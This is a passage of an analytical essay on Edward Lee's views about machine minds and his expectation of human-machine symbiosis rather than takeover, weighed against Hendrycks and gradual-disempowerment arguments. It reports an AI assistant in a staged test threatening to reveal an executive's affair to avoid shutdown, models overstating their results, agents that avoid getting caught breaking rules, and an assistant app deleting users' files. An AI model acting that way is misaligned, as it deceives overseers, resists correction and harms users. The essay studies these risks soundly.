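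Defenders of mind uploading can reasonably reply that Shannon's theorem partly supports their case, because neurons also communicate through noisy channels. The theorem's limit therefore applies inside the brain as well as to the scientist measuring it. If a detail is too faint to stand out from the noise, the next neuron can't use it reliably, so a copy that omits it should behave much like the original. The two wouldn't behave identically, because small disturbances can grow, but the original wouldn't behave identically either if it could live the same day twice with different noise.

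It remains unclear whether the copy would have experiences or be the same person. Lee is right that no outside test could settle this, but the difficulty would be just as great if brains were perfectly digital.

### Thinking with a body

Lee's other argument against dataism comes from the psychologist Esther Thelen. She held that the mind consists in the interaction of the brain with its body and surroundings, rather than sitting in the brain and receiving reports from the senses. Lee's 2022 paper illustrates this with an experiment by Johann Georg Steinbuch, who died in 1818. If you hold your hand still while a spoon rolls around in it, you can't tell what the object is, but you recognise it quickly once you grasp it and turn it over. Perception therefore depends on what the hand is doing as well as on what it feels.

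Lee infers from this that human-level AI will need far more contact with the physical world, and that such contact will make machines less digital. His evidence in 2020 was that software was advancing rapidly while robots were not. Robots that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars folded towels very slowly, and self-driving cars seemed to have stalled.

The remark about cars soon became outdated. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Robots have progressed more slowly. In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026), which discusses Lee's book, the mathematician David Mumford still ranks them well below a toddler who picks up every object in a living room. He says they can't fold clothes, which is too pessimistic, since the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry in 2024.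 But his general point about dexterity in a cluttered room supports Lee's view that robotics is harder than software.

Software without a body has made the most progress, which doesn't support the idea that intelligence needs one. Mumford himself credits language models with writing essays, solving well-described problems and being very good at coding. A defender of embodiment could say that these models rely on the experience of people with bodies, because they learn from text those people wrote. That may be true, but a machine can still get a long way without a body of its own.

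The abilities Mumford finds missing are largely social. Children take about twenty years to learn to plan and cooperate with others, and he thinks AI agents will need something like an apprenticeship. In one of his examples, Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and Claude ordered a whole supply that nobody bought.

Mumford also shows that one can take bodies seriously without giving up on computation. Following the vision scientist David Marr, he believes that brains and AI systems must solve the same problems, and that either silicon or brain tissue can carry out the solutions. Similarly, a robot that Josh Bongard and colleagues built in 2006, which Lee presents as a good example of embodiment, ran on software. It started without data on how many limbs it had, inferred the number from its own random movements,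 and developed a new gait when a leg was damaged.

### Responsibility, causation and the self

Lee has a practical reason for asking whether machines could have selves. A self-driving car may cause an accident that nobody can fairly blame on an engineer, owner or passenger, and people will then ask whether to hold the car responsible. Lee argues that responsibility requires causal reasoning, such as judging which actions would lead to a crash, and that causal reasoning requires a first-person self. Outsiders can never confirm that the car has such a self, so they can never be certain that it deserves the blame.

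Lee compares what outsiders can learn by watching a system with what they can learn by interacting with it. His 2022 paper uses an example that Brock and Ackerman published in 1981. A program receives the numbers 5 and 6 on separate inputs, repeats each one, merges the results in an arbitrary order and outputs the first two numbers. One version releases the first number immediately, while the other waits until it has both. A spectator can't tell the two versions apart, because each can produce 5 5, 5 6, 6 5 or 6 6.

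Suppose someone supplies only the 5 and connects the output to the second input through a device that adds 1. The quick version can output the first 5 early enough for it to return as a 6 and become the second number, so it may produce 5 5 or 5 6. The slow version fixes both numbers before anything comes back, so it can produce only 5 5. Only feedback reveals this difference between the two versions, though it existed before the output was connected to the input.

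In chapter 12, Lee imagines a tiny universe containing an entity that might have free will, and another version in which the entity cannot have it. An experimenter can never tell the two apart just by watching. By interacting with the entity repeatedly, the experimenter can get as close to certainty as they like, but can never be completely certain.

Chapter 12 also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that you know a secret without revealing it. The usual illustration is a ring-shaped cave with a locked door at the far end. Alice, who says she has the key, walks in by the left or right passage while Bob isn't looking. Bob then calls out the side he wants her to return by. Without the key, she can obey only if she happened to pick that side, so her chance of succeeding 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. A video of this wouldn't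 convince anyone else, because Alice and Bob could have agreed on the calls in advance. Bob's confidence comes from taking part, and he can't pass it on to a spectator, which fits Lee's view that a self is a first-person matter.

Lee considers his conclusion hard to refute, and as a statement about certainty it probably is. But nobody can be certain that another human has a self either, and Lee admits that most of his questions about machines apply equally to people. Courts hold people liable without that certainty, and they also hold companies liable, though a company has no first-person self.

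The step from causal reasoning to a self is weaker. Lee relies here on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that establishing causes requires either intervening in a system or combining observation with prior assumptions. Lee calls these assumptions subjective, but in Pearl's formal account they are a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a program can calculate what follows from it.

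Suppose that 80% of women and 40% of men recover from an illness whether or not they take a certain drug, and that three quarters of the women but only a quarter of the men choose to take it. If there are equal numbers of each, 70% of those who take the drug recover, against 50% of those who don't, so a useless drug looks effective. If the diagram shows that sex affects both the choice and the recovery, Pearl's method is to take the recovery rate for each sex and average over the whole population:

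P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

Here "do" means that someone gives people the drug instead of watching who takes it. The result without the drug is also 0.6, so the drug has no effect. Somebody or something has to supply the diagram, but the calculation doesn't need a self. The assumptions are "subjective" only in that they didn't come from the data.

Lee's own example of intervention makes this problem worse. The software that tests page designs on Facebook's users can learn which features cause more clicks, and he counts this as reasoning about causes. Such software may have a first-person self in some thin sense, but then engineers can confirm that by reading the code. If Lee means a richer kind of self that nobody can confirm, then causal reasoning evidently doesn't require one.

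### After ChatGPT

Lee's opinion of machine intelligence has risen since 2020. In a lecture in Vienna in May 2022, he argued that recent AI resembles intuition more than step-by-step reasoning, and that useful explanations of its decisions are therefore unattainable. The paper from that spring makes the same case and predicts that someone will train a network to give convincing explanations for any decision, which would lead people to trust it too much.

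In his 2024 chapter, *Are We In Control?*, Lee treats the image generators of 2022 as proof that machines can be creative, a question the book had left open. He is impatient with critics who say that language models don't truly understand, since nobody knows how humans understand. He suggests that AI may already have reached human-level intelligence, which in his view depends more on intuition and preconceptions than on logic.

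This is hard to reconcile with the book. Language models have no bodies, and they run on digital computers in discrete steps. In the 2022 paper, Lee answers that the computer is only simulating, by brute force, a process that is not fundamentally algorithmic. But if a simulation can reach human-level intelligence, it is unclear why a simulated brain could not have a mind. Lee does not address this difficulty in the chapter.

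He has concentrated instead on what it means for engineering. In *Certainty or Intelligence*, an April 2024 talk, Lee points out that designers of autonomous systems want proof that only safe behaviour is possible, but also want the systems to adapt to situations nobody has seen before. He suggests, surprisingly for an advocate of deterministic models, that these goals may be fundamentally incompatible. He returned to the subject that autumn in a conference paper, *Certainty vs. Intelligence* (2024).

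Lee's arguments about bits, bodies and selves address whether machines can have minds like ours. They don't rule out a different kind of intelligence that surpasses ours, and Lee partly grants in the book that one already exists. In his Rorotoko essay, he expects machines that act on the physical world to become enormously more capable even if they never acquire a self. One of his examples is AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. It beat the best human players, and whether it had a self made no difference to the result.

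## Why Lee expects symbiosis and not a machine takeover

If a machine can outdo people without having a self, it could presumably also replace them without one, so Lee needs another reason to expect a peaceful future. In the 1951 lecture that opens Lee's chapter on pathologies, Turing remarked that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

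Lee's reason is that machines depend on people. He gives the argument most fully in his FUTURES Podcast interview, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Software can't yet reproduce or improve without human help.
2. When one living process depends on another, variants that badly harm the partner tend to die out.
3. People also notice the harm and fight it, which suppresses those variants further.
4. So the symbiosis will probably grow stronger, and competition between the partners weaker.
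5. The harms that still occur are "pathologies", or illnesses within a symbiosis, and people should treat them as illnesses instead of preparing for a war.

Lee compares machines to gut bacteria partly because he considers one human being far more complex than all the computers on the planet put together. People still depend on the simpler partner, and someone who takes too many antibiotics can become dangerously ill. Lee would like people to approach ransomware, or the effects of social media on children, more like a doctor trying to restore that patient's bacteria than a general trying to destroy an enemy.

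Lee says that evolution is hard to predict and that the relationship could turn parasitic, with humans living off machines that no longer need them, though he thinks this is unlikely. Kubes reports that Lee also accepts that rapid coevolution may help a species yet be deadly for many individuals. In his Rorotoko essay, Lee calls his view "no less scary" than stories of a takeover.

Lee worries most about people who deliberately build destructive technology, and his argument does not rule out that danger. Missiles, for example, depend completely on their makers, who keep building them to kill other people.

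### Do parasites become milder?

Lee illustrates the second premise with the coronavirus. He says that some earlier viruses killed their hosts too quickly to spread far, and that the coronavirus spread more easily because it killed fewer people. Biologists once widely believed that parasites evolve to be milder for this reason. Most now think that whether they do depends on how the harm a parasite causes is connected to its spread.

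Roy Anderson and Robert May set out the standard model in *Coevolution of Hosts and Parasites* (1982). In a simple version, the number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect early in an outbreak is

R = β / (μ + α + γ)

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, α is the rate at which the infection kills, μ is the rate of death from other causes and γ is the rate of recovery. If β is fixed, a lower α always raises R, because the host stays alive and infectious for longer. Lee would then be right. But a parasite that multiplies faster is often both more infectious and more deadly.

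Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ + γ is 0.1 per day and β is the square root of α. Someone with a mild strain (α = 0.01) infects 0.1 people a day for about nine days, or 0.9 people in all, so the strain dies out. A strain with α = 0.1 kills half the people it infects, but it spreads the most of the three, with each host infecting 1.6 people. With α = 0.4, each host infects only 1.3 because hosts die so soon.

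Something similar happened to Australian rabbits with the myxoma virus, which killed more than 99% of infected rabbits when scientists released it in 1950 to control them. Somewhat milder strains took over within a few years, but the most common strain still killed at least 70% of ordinary laboratory rabbits. Once wild rabbits had evolved some resistance, the virus became more virulent again. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Summary*, from an evolution textbook, describes the Red Queen hypothesis that species may keep evolving indefinitely because the species they interact with keep changing.

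The coronavirus is not a good example for Lee either. It spreads mostly before patients become severely ill, so a death weeks later does little to reduce its spread. Severity rose when the Delta variant displaced earlier variants in 2021, then fell when Omicron displaced Delta.

Technology can also spread through the harm it does. In Lee's own account of Facebook, selection favoured addiction, which is a pathology. Cigarettes are a clearer case. They can't exist without people and kill up to half of the long-term smokers who don't quit, but they have sold well for more than a century because the deaths come after decades of purchases.

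Lee would answer that people fight back, as they did against WannaCry. This program spread to more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, encrypted their files and demanded about $300 to unlock them. Lee describes the response as inoculating the machines with antibodies. Microsoft had released the crucial patch two months earlier. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, halted most of the outbreak by registering a web address that the program checked before doing its damage. The response worked, but it was deliberate engineering, which Lee elsewhere says has less influence than people think.

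After WannaCry, selection made ransomware a better parasite, not a harmless one. WannaCry was a rather poor parasite because its operators had no reliable way to tell who had paid, so victims had little reason to pay. Later gangs often returned the files, which made paying more attractive, and the research company Chainalysis estimated that they collected more than $1 billion in 2023.

Garnier (2022), in *Mutualists construct the ecological conditions that trigger the transition from parasitism*, names two mechanisms that can help make a partnership stable. Hosts may pass the symbiont to their own offspring, so that it prospers only if the hosts do, or they may be able to control their partner. Both mechanisms require features that may be missing at first. Most software spreads from user to user and gains nothing from its users having healthy children. People have some control over software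 because they can delete a program, patch it or prosecute its owner, but that control weakens as they come to depend on the program.

This reasoning is also hard to apply to a takeover because there is only one humanity. Selection removes lethal strains of a virus because there are many hosts, and when a strain wipes out one village, milder strains survive in the next. Lee says that when a very destructive process depends on its victim, both are likely to die out. That is a reason to doubt that machines would gain from a takeover, but it doesn't rule out badly made machines attempting one.

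### How much do machines still need people?

Lee likes to ask what would happen if every computer shut down today. His answer is mass starvation and far more deaths than the coronavirus caused. This happened on a small scale in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

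This shows how much people need machines, but Lee's first premise is that machines need people. The two are easy to confuse because a symbiosis usually involves both, but only the machines' dependence on people protects people. Human dependence on machines makes people less safe, because they can't threaten to switch off a system they can't live without.

Lee points out in the interview that machines, for their part, wouldn't progress very rapidly if people stopped working on them. His 2022 slides describe humans as midwives to software, but he ends them by saying that machines are developing "an autonomous agency" and a form of self-maintenance. He evidently doesn't regard their dependence on people as permanent.

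Mumford accepts most of Lee's framework but worries about this point. He thinks losing our machines would return us to the Dark Ages, and he describes new products as mutations. One example is OpenClaw, an app that lets an AI assistant act on a user's emails and files with little supervision. It sometimes deleted important files or answered emails in the wrong tone, and wary users bought a separate laptop to run it on. Mumford expects OpenClaw to go extinct as people adapt to better inventions.

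AI systems have become so good at coding that Mumford expects them to join human programmers in writing "their own updates". He calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the old theory that creatures pass on improvements they acquire during their lives, and fears that it could lead to robots that nobody controls. Software has arguably always been Lamarckian, since programmers keep the improvements they make, but now the machines would be making improvements too.

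This has largely happened for the writing of code. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. People still decide what to build, though perhaps not for long. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

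Inventing better ways to train AI is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to match a recent human-invented training method that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The test shows that a company can automate nearly all of its coding and still need people for some of the ideas, though a single task can't show how far machines are from improving themselves unaided.

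The physical work is further from automation. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A machine of the latest generation arrives in about 250 crates, and some 250 engineers need six months to install it. To supply electricity, crews have to build power stations, string cables and repair both after storms.

Repair inside the data centre is partly automatic. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly by faulty hardware. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that software handled nearly all the recoveries and that the run needed significant manual intervention only three times. But a person still has to replace a dead chip.

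Lee's first premise therefore still holds, and because robots have progressed slowly, it will probably hold longer for electricians than for programmers. But it protects fewer people than he suggests. Machines need the workers who build and run them, the customers who pay for them, and the people who feed these workers and customers. Together, these groups could number far fewer than eight billion.

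### Natural selection without the happy ending

Two later arguments start from premises close to Lee's but reach much more pessimistic conclusions. Neither is presented as a response to him. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for Darwinian evolution, and he expects selection to favour selfish ones.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it has no malice and no concept of what a person is.

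Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents rules of varying strictness. An agent with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will tend to make more money. Rivals copy it or fall behind. Managers check its work carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake. Eventually such agents run parts of the power grid and the financial system, and people can no longer easily deactivate them. Lee would call that last stage obligate symbiosis, while Hendrycks sees it as part of how humans lose control.

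He also expects selection to favour agents that protect themselves, and Mumford describes a test in which one did. Anthropic gave an AI office assistant planted emails showing that the chief executive was having an affair, then told it that the executive was about to switch it off. It threatened to reveal the affair. The scenario was staged and didn't involve natural selection, but it still poses a problem for Lee's comparison with illness, because an infection can't learn a doctor's secrets and use them to prevent treatment.

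Hendrycks's argument is mostly verbal. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks hadn't built a formal model, since such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics. The same question applies to Lee. The simple model of virulence above suggests that a formal model's result would depend on numbers neither of them has, such as how much business a company gains by loosening an agent's rules and how much it loses when the agent gets caught.

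In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument that doesn't depend on AI being selfish. They agree with Lee that dependence keeps a relationship friendly, and ask what happens when the dependence ends. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Economies and governments have had to serve people reasonably well because they couldn't function without them. Even brutal regimes tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs.

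If AI does the work more cheaply, that pressure weakens. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Citizens might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that profit from replacing them could spend some of that money to change policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain comfortable for a long time while losing their influence. In the worst case, people could become unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

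This happened to horses through no fault of their own. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. The comparison with people is imperfect because people can vote.

Countries that rely on oil revenue are a closer comparison, since their governments also depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many of them are autocracies, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies. Norway is not, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. Good institutions can therefore outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them, at least for some decades and in a country whose people still work.

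*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Lee could use this point, because a system that impoverished its customers and destabilised the countries that make its chips would damage its own supply, and its progress might stall before people had fully lost power. But the stall would have to come early enough to prevent that loss, and a few rich companies trading mainly with each other might avoid it altogether.

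Symbiosis and disempowerment can also occur together. Mumford's everyday example of symbiosis is people and cows, which give us milk in return for shelter and opportunities to breed. Cattle have been a great evolutionary success, with more than a billion alive, but people decide when each one dies. Mitochondria, the parts of the cell that descend from the swallowed bacteria in Margulis's theory, have lost nearly all of their original genes and can't live on their own. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* describes a 2025 paper in *PNAS* suggesting that humans could likewise become components of an entity that AI coordinates. According to the paper, it is hard to predict whether such a change would be adaptive.

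### How Lee could reply

Lee's best answer to Hendrycks is probably that breeding differs from evolution in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and that Hendrycks's argument is not compelling as it stands. Dogs descend from wolves, but many generations of living with people have made them far tamer. AI companies can similarly keep the models that behave well, and customers can abandon an assistant that deletes their files. This fits Lee's description of programmers as partly designers and partly breeders.

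That answer would weaken Lee's own position. Breeders must be able to tell a tame animal from one that behaves only while watched, and they must agree enough among themselves that nobody profits from breeding fierce ones. Both require much more deliberate control than the nudging Lee thinks possible. If people have that much control, he has been too hard on digital creationism. If they don't, the competition among companies that Hendrycks describes looks more realistic than the stable partnership Lee expects.

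Gradual disempowerment is easier for Lee to accept, because it is a pathology in his sense. Each step is a feedback loop between people and machines, not an invasion, and it leads to a result few people would have chosen. Thinking of it as a slow illness also suggests treating it early, while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and Lee doesn't supply one. But he thinks symbiosis is safe because machines depend on people, which implies that the time to negotiate is while they still depend on human workers such as electricians.
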